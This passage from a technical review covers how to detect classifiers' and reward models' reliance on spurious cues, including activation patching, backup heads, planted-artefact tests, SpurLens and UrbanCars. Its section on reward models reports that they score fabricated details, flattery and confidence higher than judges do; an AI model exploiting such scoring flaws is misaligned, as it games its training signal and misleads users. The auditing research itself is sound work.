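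Reber and colleagues' proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes do not interact with the attribute under test. Redundant cues break this assumption. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus if a response is either long or neatly formatted, and the rewriter always tidies the formatting. Both rewrites then get the bonus, so length appears to have no effect. Reber and colleagues also define one effect for responses that have the attribute, which corresponds to a removal test, and another for responses that lack it, which corresponds to an insertion test. They report that the two effects can differ substantially, so an auditor should look at both.

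Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for unsuspected cues. A language model proposed attributes that high-scoring responses seemed to share, then varied the most promising ones over several rounds. Three rewriters produced versions of each response with and without the attribute. An attribute counted as a bias if the reward model preferred it and a strong language model, acting as judge, did not.

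Ten of the 17 candidate artefacts for Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, passed the final test. The strangest was putting three spaces between words, which raised the score of answers to political questions. Prompted by another finding, Wang and colleagues also tested adding invented details about events that never happened. This raised the average score by 2.52, but the judge preferred the answers with invented details in only 16% of pairs. Using several rewriters makes it less likely that one rewriter's habits explain a result, but Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the rewriters changed nothing else.

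Some cues matter only in certain contexts. Skywork-V2-8B strongly preferred lists in how-to guides, with an average gain of 2.30, but showed almost no preference across a broad mixture of prompts, so averaging over all prompts would have hidden the effect. In tests with planted biases, the search rarely proposed an attribute that was present in nearly all of the sampled responses or in almost none.

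Other researchers test cues they choose in advance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used controlled pairs of responses to test length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and found that models preferred the response with the exaggerated feature in more than 60% of cases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models were still biased towards length, agreement with the user and overconfidence, despite earlier efforts to remove these biases. It also found biases related to answer order and the style of particular language models.

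Correcting one cue can shift the problem to another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), measures against length bias are most likely to redirect training pressure towards flattery and expressed confidence. If a chatbot can earn a high score in several ways, blocking one leaves the others available. An auditor who then retests only for length bias would miss the shift.

### Surface cues in language models

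A language model's description of its reasoning may leave out a cue that affected its decision, so reading the description is no substitute for changing the input and seeing whether the decision changes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested seven models on three decision tasks, varying one property of the input at a time to find properties that changed decisions without appearing in the models' written reasoning. It found effects of gender and race in hiring, which earlier researchers had identified by hand, and new effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing.

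An intervention can show that a language model relies on a cue, but not where the model learned it. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate certain sentence structures with certain topics, and perform worse when a familiar structure appears with a different topic. The researchers call their explanation for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on the data where they had found the correlation.

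## What changes when the redundancy lies inside the network?

A network can contain several components that detect the same artefact. Suppose it has two tube detectors, T₁ and T₂, that each output 1 when the X-ray shows a tube, and it computes sigmoid(−5 + 10 × max(F, T₁, T₂)), where F is again 1 for a fluid shadow. For an X-ray with a tube and no fluid, it returns 0.9933. Erasing the tube from the picture lowers this to 0.0067, so editing the input reveals that the network relies on the tube. But switching off either detector alone inside the network leaves the result at 0.9933, because the other detector still outputs 1.

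Most research on such redundancy concerns transformers, the networks used in current language models. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each word's position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. The final total determines a score, called a logit, for each possible next word, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

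### How activation patching works

An activation is the output of a component for a particular input. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the procedure with an example from grammar:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect and need different continuations, such as "The manager" (is) and "The managers" (are).
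2. Run the network on "The managers" and store one component's activation.
3. Run it on "The manager" and record the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
4. Run it on "The manager" again, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored one and let all later components recompute.
5. Record the difference between the logits again. The amount by which it has changed is the component's indirect effect.

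Ablation is a related test that replaces the activation with zero, its average or its value on an unrelated input. Patching can work in either direction. Copying an activation from an X-ray without a tube into the run on an X-ray with one is a removal test on a component, which researchers call "noising". The reverse is an insertion test, called "denoising".

### Why testing one component at a time misses causes

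Mueller argues that these tests systematically miss components that are each sufficient for an effect. In the paper's example, neurons A₁ and A₂ both feed a neuron B. Either one alone raises B almost to the level that produces the behaviour, and both together raise it only slightly further. Removing one hardly changes B, so a search that tests neurons one at a time misses both.

The two neurons may detect different things. One might respond to geographical terms and the other to political terms, while B predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, both would always be active. Mueller therefore recommends varied test data, in which one kind of term sometimes appears without the other.

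In preemption, an active component keeps a backup from taking effect. Mueller writes that ablation would find the active component but not the backup. However, ablation would also miss the active component if the backup fully replaced the lost effect.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In real language models, the replacement is usually partial. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". Earlier researchers identified three "name-mover" heads that help produce this answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the correct name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and that removing all three heads lowers this lead by only 0.28, about 11%.

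Eight backup heads make up much of the difference. Their direct contribution to the lead rises from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers are removed. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the model's answer, then ablated the layer and measured how far that logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution, even though ablation can also disrupt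 later layers. When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers reversed about 70% of the expected fall.

Some of this compensation isn't preemption. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lower it less when an earlier layer has stopped raising it, which is negative feedback rather than a backup cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identifies normalisation, the step that rescales the running total, as another source of compensation. Removing a component usually makes the total smaller, so normalisation magnifies whatever remains. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed to check for this effect, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

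One early explanation was that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so this can't be the whole explanation. Some behaviours also seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit (the set of connected components behind a behaviour) for the concept of animacy from four models, then searched what remained and found no strong compact replacement. However, the search used gradient-based estimates for individual connections, which could miss a replacement that was itself redundant.

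### Evidence of simultaneous overdetermination

Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had demonstrated preemption in large language models, but not groups of simultaneously active components, each sufficient on its own. The best evidence since then comes from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which sorted the connections in GPT-2 small into three types by comparing removal tests with insertion tests.

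| Type of connection | Effect of removing one | Effect of inserting one |
|---|---|---|
| AND (all are necessary) | Large | Small |
| OR (any one is enough) | Small | Large |
| ADDER (effects add up) | Noticeable | Noticeable |

Chen and colleagues found connections of all three types. In the task with Mary and John, the OR connections that fed the same component nearly always came from components with the same function, as one would expect of duplicates. The labels depend partly on where each search stops. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, additive connections end up in the wrong group. They reduce this problem by keeping the same number of connections from each search.

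The insertion test also helps distinguish overdetermination from preemption. It copies in a component's activation from the normal run, and a completely dormant backup has no useful activation to copy. The OR connections must therefore have been at least partly active in that run. But the backup heads were partly active too, with a contribution of 0.57, so GPT-2 small may have no sharp boundary between the two.

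*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) suggests that redundancy can increase during training. Late in the training of models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, removing a single head no longer identified the components that let them copy earlier text. The smallest group of heads whose removal destroyed this ability grew from one or two in small or early models to three in large, late ones. Group removal doesn't distinguish simultaneous causes from backups. These results weaken Mueller's caveat but don't fully answer it for the largest models, since the models tested are small by current standards.

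### Injecting activations and removing sets

Mueller's main remedy is to inject high activations into inactive components as well as ablate active ones. A component then counts as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. In the network with two tube detectors, activating either one for an X-ray with no tube would raise the probability to 0.9933.

Chen and colleagues added insertion tests to three existing search methods. Deleting the resulting circuits damaged the model's performance more than deleting circuits of the same size found by removal tests alone. Yet both kinds reproduced the model's normal output about equally well, so reproducing the output is a poor check for missing causes. A circuit with only one of the two tube detectors would give every diagnosis correctly, but a developer who deleted that circuit would leave the other detector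 in place.

Injection can also mislead in the opposite way, because an injected activation may show what a component could do without showing that it ever does so on real inputs. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) cites earlier work in which patching changed a model's behaviour through an internal direction that the model doesn't normally use.

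Another remedy is to ablate sets of components but, as with groups of input features, there are too many sets to test them all. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of 11, the number of name movers and backups combined. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. It removes the component with the largest effect, then repeats the search in the altered network. This can find a backup once the main component is gone, but it has no useful starting point if every single removal has almost no effect, as with the two tube detectors. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) likewise warns that ranking components by their individual patching effects can miss mechanisms that only a search over combinations would find.

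Gong and colleagues avoid the full search when the main components are already known. Their method measures each remaining head's effect before and after removing those components, then ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. They prove that the usual measurements on the intact model cannot distinguish some backups from irrelevant components. On the task with Mary and John, their ranking identified the eight backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. It worked less well on other mechanisms, where its average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12.

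*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) instead uses the network's weights to choose sets of components, by calculating which components can read one another's outputs. Removing one group of closely connected heads reduced a model's ability to copy patterns from its input by 94.7%. The method needs no prior list of main components, but the weights show only which connections are possible.

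Removing a large set of components can harm a network even if they have nothing to do with the behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore compares each removal with the removal of a random set with the same number and types of components. Without this control, an auditor could mistake general damage for evidence that the network relies on an artefact.

### Do the effects simply add up?

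Mueller anticipates the objection that these problems apply to yes-or-no causation, whereas effects in a network are graded. If two components each add to a logit, removing either one lowers it measurably. Mueller accepts that multiple causes in networks are often additive, and Chen and colleagues found that ADDER connections contributed much more to the output than AND or OR connections.

Mueller replies that graded effects can still level off, as in the two-neuron example. Researchers also usually keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold, which turns a graded measurement into a yes-or-no result. Some kinds of feature may be encoded redundantly more often than others, so the omissions could be systematic.

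Khemais proves that a yes-or-no verdict can hide causes even in a purely additive network. Suppose two tube detectors each add 3 to a score when a tube is present and subtract 1 when it is absent, and the network diagnoses effusion if the score is positive. An X-ray with a tube scores 6 and one without scores −2. Switching off one detector (ablation) changes these scores to 3 and −1, so neither diagnosis changes. But copying one detector's activation from the X-ray with a tube into the run without one (patching) gives 3 − 1 = 2, which reverses the diagnosis. Each detector therefore appears decisive under patching but irrelevant under ablation. The score would still show the effect of ablation, since it falls from 6 to 3 on the X-ray with a tube, which is a good reason to measure scores as well as decisions.

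Whether the effects of removing components add up still needs checking in each case. Removing the name movers and their backups together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) examined ten components that inflate language models' stated confidence and found that removing them together had much less effect than the sum.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

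In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) located an unwanted cue inside a network and removed it. They trained a classifier on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

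The classifier was a linear model whose inputs were the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as words related to nursing.

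Their method, SHIFT, estimated how much the classifier's performance on the training data would change if each feature were set to zero. This gave a circuit of 67 features. The researchers examined the text that activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" more likely. The researchers then set all 55 to zero at once.

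| Classifier | Correct profession | Prediction matches gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time. The first row implies that the original classifier was right about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. Removing the features raised accuracy on female professors and male nurses to about 85%. Retraining on the same biased biographies then improved the classifier without restoring much of the bias. Removing neurons worked much less well, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data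 to choose them.

The search estimated the effect of removing one feature at a time, so it could have missed fully redundant features. It still found enough features to remove most of the dependence on gender, which suggests that the features' effects were largely additive. When the researchers judged the features, they also knew that gender was the unwanted cue. SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge in principle, but the experiment didn't test whether people could recognise a cue they weren't expecting.

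Later work has reproduced the result on the same dataset. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used more specialised autoencoders and raised accuracy from 88.5% to 90.2% and worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's accuracy with fewer features and less computation. But gender is an unusually easy cue to recognise because names and pronouns indicate it directly. A hospital's scanner settings might not produce any feature that a person could identify.

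### When removing one component changes nothing

If an auditor had removed only the feature for female-related words and the predictions had stayed the same, the classifier could still have relied on gender, because other features in the circuit responded to gendered names and pronouns. Even removing all the gender features might not change the predictions for male professors and female nurses, because words about their work support the same answers as gender does. The auditor would therefore need to test female professors and male nurses.

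McGrath and colleagues caution that a weak ablation effect does not mean a component is unimportant, and that important components may be especially robust to ablation. Changing a cue in the input is usually a better way to test whether a network uses it at all, because the change reaches every component that detects the cue. Here, the auditor could swap the names, pronouns and other gendered words in a biography and leave the description of the work unchanged. If the predicted profession changed, the classifier would be relying on gender, whatever the result of removing any one feature.

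## How well do explanations expose artefacts in tests where the answer is known?

In many of the experiments so far, nobody knew for certain what the network relied on, so they couldn't tell whether an explanation was right. Researchers avoid this problem by building classifiers with a known defect. They plant an artefact in the training images of one class, train a network and confirm that it relies on the artefact. Then they check whether an explanation would reveal this to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

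Confirming that a network uses a planted correlation matters because the network may ignore it. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, varied how often pairs of objects appeared together in training photos. For 5 of the 13 pairs, even a near-perfect correlation caused little or no loss of accuracy on balanced data. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped Waterbirds, a popular test that pairs water birds with water backgrounds and land birds with land. The three vision models in the study did not seem to have learned the correlation, so an explanation that left out the background would have been correct.

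The clearest way to confirm that a network relies on an artefact is to put the artefact where it contradicts the right answer. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a coloured square to some of the dog photos in a training set, then pasted the same square onto photos of ships. The more dog photos had the square during training, the more often the network mistook the marked ships for dogs.

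### A tag, some stripes and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues ran a thorough version of this test in 2022. They imagined an engineer who receives a network for grading knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. They used three tasks: estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray and identifying ten breeds of dog. They altered one class of each dataset by adding a small tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. Their insertion score separated the networks that relied on the artefact from normal ones.

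They tested three families of explanation:

- **Feature attribution** scores each pixel. They chose four methods based on gradients.
- **Concept activation** starts from a concept that the user supplies, such as "hospital tag". A method called TCAV collects images that show the concept, finds the direction inside the network that separates them from other images, and measures how sensitive a class score is to that direction.
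- **Training-point ranking** finds the most influential training images, as instance attribution did for text.

For feature attribution, they measured the similarity of two maps on a scale where 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods.

| Artefact and comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
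|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: reliant network's map and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Tag: normal network's map and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Tag: reliant and normal networks' maps for images without a tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Blur: reliant network's map and an ideal map showing only the blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |

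The maps of reliant networks highlighted the tag (first row), but the maps of normal networks highlighted it almost as much. For dogs, the plain gradient method scored 0.71 on the reliant network and 0.76 on the normal one, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told from that whether the network relied on it. Part of both scores may come from the measure itself. A tag covers little of the image, so a map that is dark almost everywhere resembles the ideal map whether or not it highlights the tag.

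The third row simulates an engineer who has only images without the artefact. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer. Their results support this most clearly for guided backpropagation, whose maps for the two networks had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75. The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, so their maps did differ between the networks, but an engineer usually has no normal version of the network for comparison.

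All four methods did badly on the blur, even for images that contained it. A blurred background has no outline for a map to highlight, and it covers much of the picture.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it raised no false alarms on normal networks, but it failed on the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the regions of the hand that radiologists inspect, the results did not differ significantly between networks that relied on an artefact and normal ones. The method therefore worked only for someone who already suspected the artefact. A related method, ACE, finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

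Training-point ranking had the same limitation. Given a test image with a tag, it returned more tagged training images when the network relied on the tag, but an engineer would have to choose such a test image and notice the common feature. Worse, one standard quality check measures the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's class. That share also rose when the network relied on the tag, so the explanations scored higher because of the defect.

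### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible artefacts but not the other. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
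|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the reliant network. Without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV still rated the reliant network one point below the normal one, while those with no explanation rated the two equally. The lower rating was a neutral 3, which would not stop a hospital from installing the network.

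Later studies with people also give reasons for caution. *Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 thesis, describes experiments in which participants studied explanations and then predicted the decisions of a classifier, in one case a classifier deliberately biased in telling huskies from wolves. It reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the decisions than no explanation. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether extra material in an explanation could persuade people that a biased model was fair and useful. Participants reviewed eight profiles of bar exam candidates and judged who would pass. The study concludes that such material leads people to support the model more than they should. An artefact can therefore escape notice even when the explanation contains no false statement, if the extra material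 is reassuring enough.

### Methods that name the artefact

None of the methods in the 2022 test put an unknown artefact into words, but several newer methods do, usually by having a language model describe what the classifier seems to respond to.

In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted correlations by choosing which recordings to include. In one training set, every clip of applause also contained laughter. They paired dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech and liquids with female speech in the same way. To test whether the network relied on the companion sound, they replaced the test clips of the target sound with clips that lacked the companion. Recall, averaged over target and other clips, fell from 0.943 to 0.868 for applause and from 0.847 to 0.579 for liquids. It also fell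 significantly for birds and cars, but not for dogs, so the network had learned four of the five shortcuts.

The method masks short stretches of a clip to find the tenth of it that most affects the classifier's output. Six audio-language models then describe that tenth without being told what the researchers planted. A language model looks for concepts that recur across 30 clips, and the method keeps those on which at least three of the six models agree. It reported "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking" for three of the learned shortcuts. For birds and wind it reported only "continuous sound", so a person would have to listen to the clips to investigate further. It correctly did not report clocks.

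This is a much better result than those of 2022, but the evidence that the method avoids false alarms is weak. The method also reported no companion sounds for networks trained on clean recordings, but those recordings contained none. The dog clips with clocks were the only case where a companion sound was present and the network ignored it. If laughter overlaps with applause, a model that describes the important tenth of a clip will probably mention laughter whether or not the classifier uses it. A stronger test would apply the method to a classifier that ignores laughter, using clips that contain it.

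*S²COPE* (2026) examined a real artefact, the coloured calibration patches that appear in photos of benign skin lesions. Without any prompting about patches, its concept generator produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch". The researchers then removed training images that matched those concepts and retrained the classifier. Before retraining, pasting a patch onto a correctly classified malignant lesion caused an error in 74.9% of cases. Afterwards the figure was still 59.9%, so the method named the artefact correctly, but removing the matching images left most of its effect in place.

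*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) aims to remove the need for a human inspector too. It maps the connections between concepts inside a vision transformer, then looks for concepts that feed into a class but rarely occur with it in unbiased images. Its examples, freight cars and hummingbirds, come from an ordinary network with no planted artefact, so they don't show how often the method misses an artefact.

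Concept methods can themselves rely on the kind of artefact they are meant to detect. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that the direction TCAV-style methods learn for a concept can classify images accurately while depending heavily on something that often appears with the concept. For example, a direction learned from X-rays with drains might detect fluid instead. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that simple probes identified concepts consistently when the correlation between two concepts was at most 0.5, but did worse at higher correlations. One specialised autoencoder still performed well at a correlation of 1, so this weakness may be fixable.

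### SpurLens and models that read images and text

Chatbots that accept pictures can answer questions about thousands of kinds of object, far too many for a person to think of every misleading cue. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated the search:

1. GPT-4 lists things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. It starts with 32 candidates and filters out unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object.
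2. An object detector ranks photos by how clearly each candidate appears in them.
3. The model under test answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the object is present, for the 50 or 100 photos at each end of the ranking.
4. SpurLens reports the candidate that makes the largest difference to the answers.

It runs this search separately on photos that contain the object and photos that don't. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was missing. When the object was missing, the model wrongly reported it in 11.2% of answers with the cue and 1.4% without. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, recognised 96.9% of objects with the cue and 86.4% without, and wrongly reported missing objects in 6.8% of answers with the cue and 0.3% without. Both models are small or old by late 2026, so the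 gaps may differ in leading systems.

Choosing the largest of many differences exaggerates its size, though Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and found evidence of a real effect. People who checked the object detector agreed with it about 90% of the time or more. Other differences between photos with and without a road raise a more serious doubt. For example, a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or half hidden.

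Hosseini and colleagues partly addressed this doubt by deleting the patches that contained the object before the model processed the picture. Qwen2-VL, another of the models, still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO answers when the cue was present and 15.1% when it was not, compared with 5.5% of answers about a completely black image. The deleted patches may leave a gap in the shape of the object, which could explain some of the false reports both with and without the cue.

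Warning Qwen2-VL about its strongest cue helped only partly. Its rate of false reports when the cue was present fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but it also recognised fewer objects when the cue was missing (88.9%, down from 91.9%).

There is no list of true cues to check SpurLens against, so nobody knows how many it misses. Hosseini and colleagues say they aimed to find strong cues reliably rather than every cue.

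### Four kinds of image

SpurLens sorts pictures by whether they contain the object, the cue, both or neither. For X-rays, the four groups would be fluid with a tube, fluid alone, a tube alone, and neither. Comparing these groups separates the artefact (the tube) from the meaningful feature it usually accompanies (the fluid).

The removal test takes away the tube and leaves the fluid, while the insertion test adds a tube where there was neither tube nor fluid. The table shows how much the tube changes the probability in each test for four classifiers.

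| Classifier | Both, compared with fluid alone | Tube alone, compared with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough (the toy classifier) | 0.0067 | 0.987 |
| Both features are necessary (the joint classifier) | 0.987 | 0.0067 |
| Uses only the tube, sigmoid(−5 + 10T) | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Uses only the fluid, sigmoid(−5 + 10F) | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who made only the left-hand comparison could easily mistake the toy classifier for one that ignores tubes. With only the right-hand comparison, the auditor could make the same mistake about the joint classifier. The other two comparisons add or remove fluid, the meaningful feature, to show whether it has any effect with and without the tube.

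It is hard to find enough images that contain only the artefact or only the meaningful feature, because the two tend to occur together. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that groups without the shortcut are underrepresented, which creates pitfalls for evaluation. Cases with only one of the two are easier to find in text, and Ravuru and Srivastava found enough for their quick screen.

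### Removing people from photos of tennis rackets

Plumb and colleagues used the four cases to study a network that detects objects in COCO photos. Their method, SPIRE, can erase one object or paste in another, using outlines that annotators have drawn around every object.

The network found 86.6% of tennis rackets in photos that also showed people, but only 41.2% in photos without people. To test whether the people caused this difference, Plumb and colleagues erased the people from photos that showed both people and rackets. The network's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time.

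By contrast, people without a racket raised the rate of false detections by only 0.5 percentage points compared with photos containing neither. These figures suggest that the network resembles the joint classifier, because a person helps it to recognise a racket but a person alone rarely makes it detect one. The average may hide exceptions, since most photos of people have nothing to do with tennis. In one photo of a player, the network still detected a racket after the researchers had erased it. A gradient map of the same photo suggested that the player didn't matter, yet erasing the player made the network miss the racket.

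Plumb and colleagues then repeated the removal test on about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which erasing one object changed the answer about the other at least 40% of the time. A search for correlations would have missed some of these pairs. For example, toothbrushes appeared with people no more often than other objects did, yet the network relied on people to detect toothbrushes. It had also learned to treat a cat as evidence that no tie was present.

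SPIRE ranks pairs only by removing objects from photos that contain both, so it has the blind spot shown in the left-hand column of the table. If either a dog or a frisbee alone were enough for the network to report a frisbee, erasing the dog would change nothing and SPIRE would not list the pair. The 29 pairs are therefore probably an undercount. SPIRE could fix this by also pasting objects into photos when it ranks pairs, as it already does to build balanced training data. Retraining on that data reduced the average gap in false detections by 28% and the gap in recognition by 14%, which left much of the reliance in place.

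### Suppressing one shortcut and strengthening another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, planted two artefacts at once. Each image in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, 95% of backgrounds and 95% of objects match the type of car. For example, a sedan usually stands in an alley beside a fire hydrant, and a truck on a forest road beside a cow.

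The table shows accuracy on images that follow the training pattern, and the change in percentage points when one or both artefacts point to the wrong answer.

| Training method | Accuracy on the usual mixture | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Resampled using background labels | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Resampled using object labels | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
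| Resampled using both sets of labels | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With standard training, each artefact looks like a moderate problem when tested alone, because the network can still rely on the other. Tested together, they lower accuracy by far more than 26.5 points, the sum of their separate effects, and leave the network right only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

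Resampling the training data to break one correlation made the network far more vulnerable to the other. When the resampling corrected for the object, a wrong background lowered accuracy by 60 points instead of about 15. Li and colleagues named the problem after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

Reliance on the remaining shortcut need not increase for this to happen, although they describe it as increased reliance. Suppose a network adds up three votes, with a weight of 0.7 for the car, 0.8 for the background and 0.8 for the object, and answers "city" if the total is positive. For a sedan with a country background and a city object, the total is 0.7 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.7, so the network correctly answers "city". If developers remove its use of the object, the total becomes 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, and the answer is wrong. The weight on the background has not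 changed; the developers only removed the redundant cause that had been hiding its effect.

Retraining may well also shift weight to the other artefact, and the figures fit both explanations. Testing the original network on images with a wrong background and no object would help tell them apart. Either way, an auditor should retest every known artefact after fixing one.

Methods that infer the shortcut instead of using labels had the same problem. EIIL, for example, treats whatever a briefly trained network has learned as the shortcut. After one pass through the data, the network mostly predicts the background, so with EIIL the accuracy lost to a wrong background fell to 4.2 points, but the accuracy lost to a wrong object rose to 24.7. After two passes the network had also learned the object, and the losses were 21.5 points for the background and 6.8 for the object. Li and colleagues' Last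 Layer Ensemble avoids this problem by training separate final layers on images with different cues altered, but it requires knowing the types of shortcut in advance.

The same paper describes an artefact that nobody had planted. Many photos of cartons in ImageNet carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and gradient maps showed a ResNet-50 network focusing on it. Li and colleagues confirmed this by putting a similar watermark on every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop over a wide range of models was 10.7 points. Altering the texture of training images to reduce reliance on texture increased the watermark's effect on the carton class. Here an attribution map helped to expose a real artefact, though a watermark in the middle of the picture is the easiest kind to see.

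*MiMu* (2025) trained networks on images with a misleading background, a watermark or both. Using both did less harm than the background alone but more than the watermark alone, so adding the weaker cue seemed to reduce reliance on the stronger one. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, found that different groups of images in one dataset can have different shortcut regions, and that a single map for the whole dataset hides these differences. Their method groups the images by these regions, and some groups contain a large share of the network's errors. It needs labels for the suspected attribute, so it is more useful for locating a known problem than for discovering a new one.

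### Do the planted tests include redundant causes?

Adebayo and colleagues confirmed, by inserting the tag, that it was enough to make the model predict the planted class, but their ideal explanation credits only the tag. That is reasonable when the tagged hand belongs to an older child, because the bones then support a different answer. When the hand belongs to the planted age group, the bones may also be enough. An explanation that correctly reported both causes would then score lower than one that left out the bones.

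The tests with ships and malignant lesions are limited in a different way, because they put the artefact in conflict with the object. The artefact then changes the prediction, which makes its effect easy to see. This is a good way to confirm that a model relies on an artefact, but an auditor who explains ordinary predictions will mostly see images in which the artefact and the meaningful feature agree.

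The audio test accidentally includes some redundancy. The network trained on applause with laughter still did fairly well on applause without laughter, so applause alone was often enough, but the method of Bolaños and colleagues still reported laughter. The test contained no clips of laughter without applause, so it can't show whether laughter alone was enough. UrbanCars does contain overlapping causes, but Li and colleagues used it to compare training methods, not explanations. White and colleagues used drawings for CLEAR Image, and Oh used tables of data. Both had redundant features and known rules, but the task was to recover the rule, not to find an artefact that a network had learned from biased data.

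A high score on a planted test therefore shows that a method can find an artefact that decides the prediction, but not that it would find a drain tube in a patient who also has fluid. A method that removes one feature at a time could pass every test with ships and still miss the tube.

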